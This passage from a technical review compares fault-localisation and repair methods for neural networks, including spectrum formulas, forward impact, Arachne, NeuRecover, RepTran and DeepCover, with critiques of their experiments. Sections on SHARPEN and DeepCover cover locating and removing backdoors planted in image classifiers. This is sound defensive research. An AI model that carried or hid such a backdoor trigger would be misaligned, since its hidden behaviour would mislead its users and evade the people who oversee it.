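| Water tank 2 | 450 | 31 | 17 |

The simple averages are 31% for the top-*k* rule and 19% for plain activation. In statistical comparisons across all cases and formulas, every version of SpectAcle beat random choice by a large margin and plain activation by a medium one. Setting *k* to 10% or 20% generally worked better than setting it between 30% and 50%.

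The clear exception is the larger cruise controller with the recovery specification, which requires the car to regain a safe distance within five seconds. Plain activation detected 27% of the faults and the top-*k* rule detected 15%. Raising *k* to 50% increased the top-*k* rule's detection rate to 22%, still below plain activation. This suggests that the faulty weights often had only moderate forward impacts, which a strict cut-off ignores. The specification alone cannot explain the exception, since the top-*k* rule did better on the smaller cruise controller with the same specification.

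Most of the listed weights had no planted fault. For the larger fuel controller and its limit on deviation, the average share without one was 97.3%, compared with 98.1% for random choice. A high share is largely unavoidable, because a list of 20% of the 675 weights contains 135, and at most five can be faulty. Even a perfect ranking would have averaged 90.7%.

The Hamming window did better than equal counting in 62.9% of the compared settings and worse in 31.8%. Equal counting did better more often on the two larger condenser networks, so decisions just before a violation are not always the most informative.

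Among the formulas, Kulczynski2 detected the most faults, followed closely by Ochiai and Jaccard, then by D* and Tarantula. Tarantula may have come last because it handles rare hits poorly, and under a top-*k* rule a weight may be hit only briefly in a single failing run.

#### What the baselines leave open

Plain activation keeps the counts but leaves out the size of each forward impact. Its lower average is good evidence that the size matters. Lyu and colleagues did not test a ranking by forward impact or another gradient score without any counts, so their experiment doesn't show how much comparing failing and passing runs adds.

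The way the faults were planted makes this gap more serious. A change had to alter the outcome of at least 10% of the runs, so the 13 test cases, which have 5,043 weights in total, yielded only 574 controllers with a single fault. This requirement selects influential weights, which forward impact is designed to find. Replacing a weight with a larger value also directly raises its forward impact. Ranking the weights by their average forward impact in failing runs might find many of the same faults.

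#### Repair and running time

Lyu and colleagues also tried to repair 12 of the faulty controllers by changing the suspicious weights. They used ContrRep, which Lyu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024). ContrRep takes a list of suspicious weights and searches for new values that maximise the share of test runs that pass, keeping the rest of the network fixed. It uses differential evolution, which maintains a population of candidate solutions and combines their values to make new ones.

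Before repair, the 12 controllers passed between 11% and 82% of their runs. Afterwards, 11 passed every run, and the other improved from 53% to 82%. But for each controller the researchers had picked the shortest SpectAcle list that contained every planted fault, which an engineer who didn't know where the faults were could not do. They also measured success on the same 100 runs that guided the search, and didn't try repairing an equal number of random weights. The result shows that a list containing the faults is usually enough for a repair on those runs.

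SpectAcle took an average of 312 seconds to run the tests for one controller, 190 seconds to calculate forward impacts, and 42 seconds to build the spectra and calculate the scores.

### Pathways of relevant neurons

Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, use attribution to select neurons in image classifiers. Their method, NP-SBFL, starts by applying layer-wise relevance propagation to each test image. In every layer, it then selects the "critical" neurons, the smallest set whose relevance adds up to more than 70% of the score for the predicted label. If that score is 10 and a layer's neurons have relevances of 6, 3, 2 and −1, the threshold is 7 and the first two neurons are critical.

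NP-SBFL then counts how often each critical neuron is active (has an output above zero) on failing and passing images. It scores the neurons with Tarantula, Ochiai or Barinel. Barinel is the share of a neuron's activations that occur on failing images, $ef/(ef+ep)$. The *k* most suspicious neurons in each layer together form a suspicious pathway.

For a misclassified image, the attribution step computes relevance starting from the wrong label. It therefore excludes neurons that fire without supporting the mistake, whereas DeepFault would count them. It can also exclude a neuron that caused the mistake by lowering the right label's score, because that neuron may have no relevance for the wrong label. The counts then separate neurons that mostly support errors from those that also support many correct answers.

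#### How much the pathways explain

Hashemifar and colleagues evaluated NP-SBFL on networks with the same architectures and accuracies as DeepFault's six, using the same kind of test with altered images. They altered the images by either single-stage or multi-stage gradient ascent. The single-stage method raises the activation of all the suspicious neurons at once. The multi-stage method works through the layers in order and is meant to keep the neurons in earlier layers active while it raises the activation of those in later ones.

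The table gives the percentage of altered images that each network still classified correctly when the neurons were selected using Tarantula, with *k* = 10 for digits and *k* = 50 for CIFAR-10.

| Network | DeepFault | NP-SBFL, single-stage | NP-SBFL, multi-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 | 56.5 | 81.6 | 34.2 |
| MNIST 2 | 71.9 | 68.4 | 35.1 |
| MNIST 3 | 80.2 | 74.2 | 30.5 |
| CIFAR 1 | 49.5 | 77.7 | 21.3 |
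| CIFAR 2 | 57.3 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| CIFAR 3 | 86.4 | 65.2 | 30.6 |

The multi-stage version of NP-SBFL caused the most errors on every network. But both versions select neurons in the same way and differ only in how they alter the images. With single-stage ascent, NP-SBFL caused more errors than DeepFault on four networks and fewer on two. Most of the improvement therefore comes from a stronger way of altering images, and is little evidence that NP-SBFL found better suspect neurons. Multi-stage ascent also changed the images more. On digits with *k* = 10, the largest change to a pixel averaged 47 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 25 for DeepFault.

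The paper's main result is a "fault detection rate" of 96.75% for the multi-stage version with Tarantula, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault with Ochiai. This rate is the share of misclassified altered images that activated the suspicious pathway, averaged over networks and values of *k*. It does not measure the share of known faults found, because Hashemifar and colleagues planted none. On the first digit network with *k* = 10, the rate was 100%, although the network still classified 34% of the altered images correctly. High rates are also easy to reach when *k* is large. In the third digit network, each hidden layer has 20 neurons, so a pathway with ten neurons per layer includes half of them.

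Under the basic relevance rule, a neuron whose output is zero has no relevance, so every critical neuron is active by definition. If the spectra cover only critical neurons, as the method's description implies, $nf$ and $np$ are always zero. In that case, Ochiai is the square root of Barinel, so the two produce the same ranking. Tarantula gives 0.5 to every neuron with hits in both failing and passing tests, so it can't rank them against each other.

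The accuracy results fit this analysis. In the multi-stage experiments, Ochiai and Barinel gave identical accuracy in 16 of 18 settings, while Tarantula's results differed. Other evidence fits less well. The reported shares of images that activate the pathway differ between Ochiai and Barinel, and the published pseudocode also counts some non-critical neurons as if they came from failing tests, so the program may have used different counts from those in the description. Either way, the results with Tarantula only weakly support the idea that relevance and spectra work well together.

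Hashemifar and colleagues also applied the multi-stage version to four more image collections, including traffic signs and facial expressions. The networks classified between 20% and 43% of the altered images correctly. The tests included no comparison method, so they show that the procedure can cause errors on other kinds of images but not that it locates faults in these networks.

### Changes in activation over time

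Tactical relies only on how neuron outputs behave over a run, not on gradients or relevance, which makes it a useful contrast to SpectAcle. Of their 3,504 faulty controllers, each with one to three planted faults, Lyu and colleagues used 716 to choose thresholds and time periods and kept the other 2,788 for the main tests.

The best of the eight activation rules records a hit for a neuron if its output rises by more than a threshold within a set period. The best period was 1.5 seconds, and the best threshold was the lowest one tried, which was the smallest output recorded for any neuron. If that output is zero, as it usually is with ReLU, any rise within the period counts as a hit.

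Tactical's detection rate measures how often its list includes the neurons whose weights the researchers had changed. Averaged over all the formulas, the 12 test cases and lists of up to 20% of the neurons, the rate was about 21% for the rule based on rising outputs. It was 20% for the simplest rule, which requires a neuron's output to exceed a threshold at least once, and 10% for random choice. Statistical tests favoured the rising-output rule over every other rule, but its average advantage over the simplest is small, so most of Tactical's success doesn't depend on tracking changes over time.

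Rules based on falling outputs did worse. Lyu and colleagues explain that a neuron becomes less influential as its output falls. This is often reasonable, but a fall can also cause a bad decision. If a neuron normally makes a car brake, a drop in its output may keep the car from braking. The output alone is not enough to detect this, whereas a gradient would at least measure how strongly the neuron affects the acceleration.

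Localisation can fail without a measure of influence. In the larger steam condenser network, the rising-output rule detected 10% of the faults, no better than random choice. The simplest rule and one based on falling outputs had the same detection rate to four decimal places. This would happen if every neuron had a hit in every run under all three rules, because the formulas could not then distinguish between neurons. SpectAcle detected 61% of the faults in a condenser network with the same layout and specification. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the rules look for neurons and SpectAcle looks for weights, and the sets of faults differ. Still, the contrast suggests that forward impact can reveal differences that activation alone does not.

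The ranking of formulas was almost the reverse of SpectAcle's. Tarantula was best, followed by Jaccard. Kulczynski2 was among the weakest, and Op2 was last. Lyu and colleagues conclude from the Tactical results that hits in passing tests matter in neural networks. In the SpectAcle paper, they attribute Kulczynski2's success partly to the importance it gives to hits in failing tests.

These findings may differ because each method defines a hit differently. Tactical's low thresholds give many neurons a hit in nearly every run, and Kulczynski2 tends to overrate such neurons. SpectAcle's top-*k* rule makes hits rarer, which reduces this problem, but Tarantula then overrates weights with very few hits. A formula that works well with one definition of a hit may not work with another.

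Tactical's results improved slightly with each increase in the number of test runs, from 20 to 100. Each run adds only one hit or non-hit to a neuron's spectrum, so many neurons have similar spectra when the test suite is small.

Lyu and colleagues also used ContrRep to adjust all the weights of the neurons that Tactical had identified. After repair, twelve controllers with planted faults passed all their runs, up from between 12% and 85%. Six controllers whose faults arose in training also passed all their runs, up from between 53% and 89%. These six cases are closer to what an engineer would face than the planted faults are. But the researchers again measured success on the same runs that the search had used, and they did not try adjusting randomly chosen neurons. In networks this small, changing many other sets of weights might have worked just as well.

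## Repair methods that start from the loss gradient

SpectAcle has to work without a loss, but one can be computed when the images are labelled. Arachne, the repair method from which SpectAcle takes forward impact, combines forward impact with the loss gradient. Its current version compares failing tests with passing ones, as spectrum-based methods do, but it uses the sizes of the scores instead of counting hits.

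Arachne is meant for cases where retraining would disrupt too many correct answers. In one test on CIFAR-10, Sohn and colleagues gave Arachne and ordinary retraining the same five images, all with the same kind of error. Retraining corrected 75% of the failing images on average, and Arachne only 44%. But 80% of Arachne's attempts corrected at least one image without breaking any of 200 passing ones, compared with 20% for retraining.

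### Two scores and a front

Sohn and colleagues changed both the localisation and the search in the revised version of Arachne. For every weight, the revised method calculates the absolute loss gradient and the forward impact on the failing tests. It then does the same on an equal number of randomly chosen passing tests. If $s_F$ is a weight's value on the failing tests and $s_P$ its value on the passing ones, the score is

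$$\frac{s_F}{1+s_P}.$$

The 1 prevents division by zero. Each weight gets a gradient score and an impact score, and Arachne keeps the weights on the Pareto front, which are those that no other weight outscores on both.

The following example has five weights.

| Weight | Gradient, failing | Gradient, passing | Gradient score | Impact, failing | Impact, passing | Impact score | On the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
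| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.30 | No |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.20 | No |

Weight 2 beats weights 3 and 5 on both scores, so neither is on the front. Weight 3 is excluded only because of the passing tests. On the failing tests alone, it has a larger gradient than weight 2 and a larger impact than weight 1, so it would be on the front.

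A weight on the front doesn't need to do well on both scores. The weight with the highest gradient score always qualifies, even if its impact is tiny, as with weight 1. The engineer also can't set the number of weights on the front, which depends on the scores. In the experiments, the front contained about 8 to 14 weights on average.

The comparison with passing tests works much like a spectrum formula such as D*, which also has failing tests in the numerator and hits in passing tests in the denominator. Sampling equal numbers of failing and passing tests stops the more numerous passing tests from dominating, which is similar to the purpose of Tarantula's use of rates.

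Arachne combines the tests before it compares weights, so it treats a weight with an impact of 10 on one failing test and 0 on nine others the same as a weight with an impact of 1 on all ten. A spectrum could distinguish them by recording one hit for the first weight and ten for the second.

The other difference is that Arachne's score depends on the scale of the loss. Suppose the loss in the example is a sum over 100 tests and we replace it with the average. Every gradient becomes 100 times smaller. This doesn't change which weights matter most, but weight 3's gradient score is now 0.0079 and weight 2's is 0.0055, so weight 3 joins the front. When the gradients are this small, the 1 in the denominator is much larger than $s_P$, so the passing tests hardly affect the score.

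Forward impacts can be just as small. In the CIFAR-10 network that Sohn and colleagues used, each output neuron receives 512 contributions, whose shares average about 0.002. Individual shares can also be very large, because Arachne divides by the plain sum of the contributions, without taking absolute values as SpectAcle does.

### Finding a planted weight

To test the ranking, Sohn and colleagues planted a fault in one weight, as described earlier, and did this 30 times for each of three networks. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which with a single faulty weight is the share of the other weights ranked below the faulty one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

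| Network | Test outcomes changed by the fault (%) | Both scores | Gradient alone | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.17 | 0.9945 | 0.9237 | 0.4726 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 0.9947 | 0.9880 | 0.4810 |
| Traffic signs | 4.94 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.4774 |

Forward impact helped most on the clothing network, where the faults had the smallest effects. On the traffic-sign network, each fault changed at least 4% of outcomes, and the gradient alone was enough to locate the faults almost perfectly.

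These rankings would be less useful to an engineer than the areas suggest. The clothing network has 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and ten outputs, which gives it 79,400 weights. An area of 0.9945 means that about 440 weights ranked above the faulty one on average, although a few bad runs could account for much of that. With the gradient alone, about 6,060 ranked above it. Both figures are far better than chance, but Arachne then changed only about eight weights in this network.

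Both gradient-based rankings also had an advantage over random choice because Sohn and colleagues planted faults only in weights with an above-average effect on the output, as measured by the gradient.

### Repairing ordinary errors

After choosing the weights to change, Arachne searches for new values by differential evolution, a population-based search that ContrRep also uses. A candidate repair scores 1 point for each test it gets right and $1/(1+L)$ for each it gets wrong, where $L$ is the loss. Points on the originally failing tests count α times as much as those on the originally passing ones, with α usually set to 10.

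The search itself doesn't use the gradient. It draws its first candidates from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of all the weights in the layer, so they can be far from a weight's current value. The gradient that helped to select the weight may therefore be a poor guide to the loss at those candidates.

To test whether both scores were necessary, Sohn and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the weights, each selecting nearly the same number. They gave Arachne a random tenth of each network's misclassified test images and averaged the results over 30 runs. The last column shows the change in the number of correct answers on the whole test set, which has 10,000 images for the first two networks and 12,630 for the traffic-sign network.

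| Network | Selection | Failing tests repaired (%) | Passing tests broken (%) | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Both scores | 10.8 | 3.1 | −14.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient alone | 13.6 | 5.9 | −103.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 1.7 | 0.1 | +9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Both scores | 8.7 | 0.7 | −17.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gradient alone | 9.5 | 0.8 | −20.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random | 5.4 | 0.3 | −6.2 |
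| Traffic signs | Both scores | 13.0 | 0.7 | +7.5 |
| Traffic signs | Gradient alone | 10.7 | 0.8 | −8.1 |
| Traffic signs | Random | 0.9 | 0.0 | +4.8 |

(The text of the paper gives 0.31% for the passing tests broken on CIFAR-10, but only the 3.1% in its results table fits the change in correct answers.)

Using the gradient alone repaired more failures than using both scores on two of the three networks, but repairs based on both scores did less damage, especially on CIFAR-10. Random selection still left two of the networks with more correct answers than Arachne did, because random selection changed so little.

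Sohn and colleagues suspect that ranking by gradient alone selects some weights with little forward impact, which then need drastic changes that affect other inputs. This explanation is doubtful, since even a small change to a weight with a large gradient has a large effect on the loss. The comparison with passing tests may explain some of the difference instead. The gradient-only ranking apparently used absolute gradients without dividing by the passing score. If so, the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of forward impact from that of comparing failing and passing tests.

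#### The first version's ablation

The first version of Arachne seemed to show a much larger benefit from the second score. It considered only the weights leading into the output layer, took the 20 with the largest gradients for each failing input, and kept the Pareto front of gradient and contribution $w_{ij}o_i$. It used no passing tests for localisation. It searched using particle swarm optimisation, in which candidate solutions move towards the best values found so far.

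Sohn and colleagues tried to correct one misclassified training image at a time in networks whose training they had stopped early. An attempt succeeded if it corrected the image without breaking any of 200 passing ones. Over 30 runs, the success rates on traffic signs were 63% with both scores, 27% with the gradient alone and 0% with random selection. On CIFAR-10 they were 37%, 20% and 0%.

But the comparison was unequal, because the two simpler methods chose only as many weights as there were failing images, here one, while the full method could choose several. In a later experiment with five failing images, the full method chose about five. Some of its advantage may have come from having more weights to adjust. This would also help explain why the gradient alone kept slightly higher mean accuracy (for example, 85.06% against 85.03% on the CIFAR-10 training images), since changing one weight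 usually disturbs a network less than changing several. The revised experiment is the better guide because it controls for the number of weights.

The two scores also overlap in the output layer, where the loss gradient of a weight is the output neuron's error signal times the hidden neuron's activation $o_i$. If a network with a softmax output gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.1 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog", the error signals of these two outputs have the same size. The gradient therefore ranks the weights into these outputs only by how active the hidden neurons are. The contribution $w_{ij}o_i$ also gives higher scores to weights from active neurons, and adds only the factor $w_{ij}$.

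#### Repairing one kind of error

Arachne does better when all the failing tests have the same kind of error. Sohn and colleagues used half of the test images for repair and the other half for evaluation. For cats misclassified as dogs, the most frequent error on CIFAR-10, the repairs removed 83% of the errors in the repair half and 71% in the evaluation half. Across five networks and their three most frequent errors, Arachne removed an average of 61.3% of the errors in new images. Apricot, an earlier method that includes further training, removed 10.2%, though the researchers had shortened its training to save time.

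These repairs also introduce errors. With α at 10, the repair for cats raised accuracy on cats by 40 percentage points but lowered accuracy on dogs by 37. With α at 1, the changes were only 5.7 and 3.8 points. In effect, Arachne made the network more likely to answer "cat" without making it much better at telling the two animals apart. This can still be useful when one error is more dangerous than its opposite, such as mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

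### Excluding weights that passing tests need

Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022), in *NEURECOVER*, attribute such damage to localisation. They point out that Arachne looked only at failing tests when choosing weights, which was true of its first version. Their method, NeuRecover, compares the final network with the one from an earlier epoch, or pass through the training data. It looks for regressed images, which only the earlier network classified correctly, and improved images, which only the final network classifies correctly.

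For each group of images, NeuRecover then lists the weights with the largest loss gradients and those with the largest contributions $w_{ij}o_i$. It selects the weights that are on both lists for the regressed images and that changed a lot between the two epochs, then removes any that are also on both lists for the improved images.

The earlier network serves as a partial reference, which an ordinary faulty network lacks. It has faults too, but it classified the regressed images correctly, so weights that handle them are known to exist. The method has no such evidence for images that the network has never classified correctly. In the experiments, the two networks were only one epoch apart, so some of the differences between them may have been random fluctuations in training.

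Tokui and colleagues tested NeuRecover on the same three image collections as Arachne. It often broke fewer than a quarter as many passing tests as Arachne, and in some cases a tenth as many. When used to fix specific kinds of failure, it consistently broke fewer than 2% of passing tests.

#### Set operations without a training history

Many organisations don't keep their training history. For them, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, use a simpler version, NeuRecoverLite, which replaces regressed and improved images with failing and passing ones:

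$$W=(B_{\text{fail}}\cap F_{\text{fail}})\setminus(B_{\text{pass}}\cap F_{\text{pass}}).$$

Each $B$ is the set of weights with the largest loss gradients, and each $F$ is the set with the largest forward contributions. With the five weights in the earlier example and lists of three, the steps are as follows:

- The failing tests give weights 1, 3 and 2 for the gradient and weights 4, 2 and 3 for the impact. Weights 2 and 3 are on both lists.
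- The passing tests give weights 3, 5 and 1 for the gradient and weights 3, 4 and 5 for the impact. Weights 3 and 5 are on both lists.
- Removing weight 3 leaves weight 2 as the only one to repair.

This is close to a spectrum with one failing and one passing test. A weight counts as hit by a test if it is on both lists, and the method keeps the weights hit by the failing test but not by the passing one ($ef=1$ and $ep=0$). The method uses only the order of the weights, so multiplying the loss by 100 has no effect, unlike in Arachne.

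The result, however, depends heavily on the length of the lists. With lists of two, no weight is on both failing lists. With lists of four, weights 2, 3 and 5 are on both failing lists but also on both passing ones, so none remain. An empty result is less likely in a real network, which has many more weights, but the cut-off is still arbitrary because a weight that barely makes the passing lists is excluded just like one at the top.

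Nakagawa and colleagues tried NeuRecoverLite at the technology company Fujitsu on a 28-layer network that sorts pictures of cars into seven classes. They wanted to correct errors on particular kinds of picture, such as partly hidden cars, without breaking any answer that was already right. They tested 66 settings, ten times each, and repaired between 16 and 309 weights in the settings they describe in detail.

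For partly hidden cars, NeuRecoverLite preserved overall accuracy but could not avoid making some correct answers wrong. It could avoid this for front and rear views, but the gain was small. When repairs had to preserve every correct answer in both the training and test data, the method typically corrected one image or none. The study didn't compare NeuRecoverLite with any other method, so it doesn't show how much the localisation contributed. It does show that excluding weights important to passing tests is not enough to make a repair safe.

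Raising the number of passing images in the search from 500 to 1,000 led to more broken answers. The researchers attribute this to the search rewarding the share of passing images that stay correct, so each broken answer reduces that reward by half as much when there are twice as many images.

### When the failure is unfairness

Unfairness makes it harder to say which tests fail. Suppose a network approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio of the women's approval rate to the men's is 0.67, below the 0.8 threshold in US employment guidelines. Every decision may still match its label, in which case no single test fails and the problem appears only when someone compares the groups.

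*FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) adapts Arachne's approach to repair unfair behaviour. It divides the data by whether the network's answer is right and by a sensitive attribute such as gender or race. It then calculates loss gradients and forward impacts for each subgroup, with more emphasis on misclassified inputs, and returns the *k* weights that contribute most to the unfair behaviour. Particle swarm optimisation then searches for new values for these weights that improve a chosen fairness measure, such as the difference between groups in overall approval rates or in approval rates among deserving applicants.

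This contrast has one more dimension than a spectrum because the method also has to compare groups. A weight can matter to errors in both groups without causing unfairness, so the method has to distinguish it from a weight that matters mainly to errors in one group. The approach fits best when one group has more errors than the other. In the approval example, the model matches every label, so there are no misclassified inputs to emphasise and the loss gradients would be small.

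Openja and colleagues tested FairFLRep on four face-image datasets and four tabular datasets. They report that it consistently improved fairness more than existing methods, including Arachne, while preserving accuracy, and that it ran faster. Leaving fairness out of either the localisation or the search made the results worse.

They also contrast it with MOON, which uses neuron spectra to select inputs for retraining. They object that activation frequencies provide only correlations and may miss the cause of the difference between groups. But a large gradient doesn't identify the cause either, as the two-weight network showed.

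### Comparing two networks

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* introduces SHARPEN, which replaces the loss gradient with Deep SHAP. For a backdoor, SHARPEN runs the same triggered image through the attacked network and its clean predecessor, and calculates how much each neuron contributes to a chosen output in each network. A neuron's score is the absolute difference between its two contributions, and a layer's score is the average of its neurons' scores. SHARPEN picks the highest-scoring layers, then the top *k* neurons within them. It can then narrow the choice to those neurons' weights with the largest products $w_{ij}o_i$.

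The search method, CMA-ES, learns which weights work well when they change together. Scoring weights separately ignores these interactions, and CMA-ES addresses this only after the weights have been selected.

Unlike spectrum-based methods, which compare different tests on one network, SHARPEN compares a clean network with a later one on the same failing test. It still uses ordinary images to provide the reference activity that Deep SHAP needs. Using the same failing image for both networks removes much of the confounding between tests. But an engineer who has the clean network could usually go back to using it, so the repair is worthwhile only if the later network has learned something worth keeping.

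The experiments covered backdoors, adversarial inputs and unfairness. The researchers tested the localisation by repairing the top-ranked neurons, the bottom-ranked ones and a random selection. The table shows the percentage reduction in the problem, with the percentage loss of accuracy in brackets.

| Problem | Top-ranked | Random | Bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 99.1 (0.6) | 0.5 (1.5) | 0.1 (0.1) |
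| Adversarial inputs, CIFAR-10 | 95.0 (0.7) | 0.5 (0.7) | 0.7 (0.1) |
| Racial unfairness, census data | 90.8 (2.4) | 36.4 (1.5) | 16.7 (3.1) |

The choice of neurons clearly matters for the first two problems. It matters less for unfairness, where choosing neurons at random still removed over a third of the problem. The experiment didn't compare Deep SHAP with ranking neurons by loss gradient or by difference in activation, so it doesn't show that Deep SHAP is better than a simpler method.

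SHARPEN also had the best average score of the complete repair methods compared, where the score is the reduction in the problem minus the loss of accuracy. Against backdoors, it scored 97.8 on the CIFAR-10 network and 86.6 on a network for larger photographs. The next best scores were 93.2 and 83.1, respectively. SHARPEN's averages include one repair that reduced accuracy by 11.3%. Its repairs took 80 seconds on average, compared with 486 for the next fastest method.

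### Repairing a Transformer

The methods so far deal with fairly small or conventional networks. *REPTRAN* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) extends Arachne to Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Transformers alternate attention with feed-forward parts, each with one hidden layer of neurons. The method repairs the last feed-forward part of an image classifier. This part has 3,072 hidden neurons and about 4.7 million weights.

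It first gives each hidden neuron a score, the product of two quantities that it scales to lie between 0 and 1. One is the neuron's average output on the failing images. The other measures how differently the neuron varies on passing and failing images:

$$\text{VDiff}_i=\Big|\sum_j|\Sigma^{\text{pass}}_{ij}|-\sum_j|\Sigma^{\text{fail}}_{ij}|\Big| .$$

Here $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the covariance of neurons $i$ and $j$, a measure of how much their outputs rise and fall together, and $\Sigma_{ii}$ is the variance of neuron $i$. RepTran multiplies each weight's loss gradient and forward impact by the score of the hidden neuron it connects to, takes a weighted average of the two results, and selects the highest-scoring weights. The engineer chooses how many weights to select, whereas a Pareto front determines the number itself.

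The VDiff term is the part of the neuron score that resembles a spectrum, but small samples make it unreliable. The experiments used between 14 and 56 failing images at a time. Two unrelated neurons will typically have a chance correlation of about 0.2, positive or negative, across 14 failing images, compared with about 0.01 across the around 9,000 passing images. VDiff adds up thousands of absolute values, so these chance correlations don't cancel, and it could be large merely because there are few failures.

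When Ishimoto and colleagues removed VDiff and kept the average output on failing images, repairs were not significantly worse. Removing the average output while keeping VDiff significantly reduced the repair rate on one of the two image collections.

#### The number of weights again

Ishimoto and colleagues tested RepTran on 18 groups of errors from two image collections, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and counted repairs on new images. RepTran corrected 74.7% of the targeted errors on average and broke 1.5% of the correct answers, while Arachne corrected 17.1% and broke 0.2%. But RepTran changed 472 weights and Arachne only 11. Changing 472 random weights corrected 8.3% of the targeted errors.

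For a fair comparison, the researchers also ranked the weights by the average of Arachne's two scores and selected the same number as RepTran. The next table shows the harmonic mean of the share of errors corrected and the share of correct answers preserved, which is high only if both shares are high.

| Weights changed | CIFAR-100: RepTran | CIFAR-100: Arachne's scores | CIFAR-100: random | Tiny-ImageNet: RepTran | Tiny-ImageNet: Arachne's scores | Tiny-ImageNet: random |
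|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 236 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 472 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 944 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.28 |

Most of RepTran's apparent advantage therefore came from changing more weights. When both methods changed the same number of weights, RepTran's repair rate was significantly higher in only one of eight comparisons, on CIFAR-100 with 11 weights. Both methods were still far better than random selection.

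The two methods achieved these similar results with largely different weights. The number of weights that both selected, divided by the number that either selected, had a median of only 0.13. Many different sets of weights can evidently correct the same errors.

Ishimoto and colleagues also compared RepTran with PRoViT, which repairs the same kind of classifier by adjusting the whole feed-forward part. One version of PRoViT uses ordinary gradient descent until the network classifies every failing image correctly. It corrected 10% more errors than RepTran on average and took 84% less time, but broke 20% more correct answers. Another version runs one round of gradient descent, then uses linear programming to find exact weight changes that satisfy a set of constraints. It corrected 5% more errors than RepTran and broke 20% fewer correct answers, but took 51% longer. In this network, selecting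 a few hundred weights had no clear advantage over adjusting all 4.7 million.

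## Direct comparisons and checks on whether a ranking is right

Researchers have directly compared spectrum-based methods with attribution methods for ranking the pixels of an image rather than the weights of a network. In *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*, Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2020) turned a single image into a test suite by covering parts of it.

### Masked images as tests

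The tool DeepCover looks for the pixels that lead a network to its label for an image, whether that label is right or wrong. It makes 2,000 copies of the image and masks a random set of pixels in each by setting them to a background colour. A copy passes if the network still gives it the original label and fails if the label changes. The tool masks fewer pixels after a failing copy and more after a passing one, which keeps the two groups roughly equal in size. A spectrum formula, such as Ochiai or Tarantula, then scores every pixel.

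Suppose five copies of a picture of a dog fail and five pass. The masks cover a pixel on the dog's face in four failing copies and one passing copy, and a pixel in the grass in two failing copies and three passing ones. If a masked pixel counts as a hit, Ochiai gives the face $4/\sqrt{5\times 5}=0.8$ and the grass 0.4. Under the definition printed in the paper, a pixel is hit when it is visible, which would give the face 0.2 and the grass 0.6 and so rank the grass first. The printed definition is presumably a slip, since the tool's results would make no sense with the ranking reversed.

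DeepCover produces an explanation by starting from a fully masked image and restoring pixels in order of rank until the network gives the original label again. Sun and colleagues compared it with five other tools. GradCAM, the most purely gradient-based of them, uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to highlight coarse regions. SHAP estimates Shapley values. LIME, RISE and Extremal alter the image and use the resulting changes in the output.

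On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, DeepCover could explain nearly 40% of the labels with no more than a tenth of the pixels, about twice as many labels as Extremal, the next best tool. Masking the 2% of pixels that DeepCover ranked highest changed the label of 60% of the pictures, while Extremal needed 4% for the same result. But DeepCover ranks pixels by masking them, and both measures also mask pixels, which gives it an advantage over methods like GradCAM that don't use masked images.

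Sun and colleagues ran a fairer test, using images with a known answer. They pasted part of a red panda onto other images and kept 1,000 that two networks both labelled "red panda". They then measured the overlap between the pasted area and each tool's top-ranked pixels, as the area they shared divided by the total area they covered. The table gives the percentage of images that reached each level of overlap.

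| Overlap of at least | DeepCover | Extremal | RISE | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 55.8 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 54.9 | 21.5 | 42.9 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 9.8 | 2.2 | 25.7 | 0 |

DeepCover does better than RISE except under a strict standard, where RISE does much better. Both methods mask random pixels, but RISE averages the network's confidence over the masked copies in which a pixel is visible, while DeepCover only uses whether the label changed. Using the size of the change in confidence may help RISE trace the panda's outline more exactly.

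Overlap is an imperfect measure, though. If the network recognises the panda by its face alone, a perfect ranking would put only the face at the top and could count as a miss. Sun and colleagues similarly found that a small part of the attacker's trigger was enough to cause the wrong answer in a face-recognition network with a backdoor. Even so, the top 8% of pixels in DeepCover's ranking overlapped by at least 0.5 with 80% of the triggers.

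### From pixels to weights

This is good evidence that spectrum formulas can compete with attribution methods, but DeepCover has an advantage over a weight spectrum because it chooses at random which pixels to mask in each test. If masked copies fail more often when a certain pixel is missing, then, apart from chance, its absence is the cause. In a weight spectrum, the network's activity on each input determines which weights are hit, so the link between hits and failures can be confounded. The equivalent of DeepCover for weights would switch off random sets of weights and record which of the damaged networks fail.

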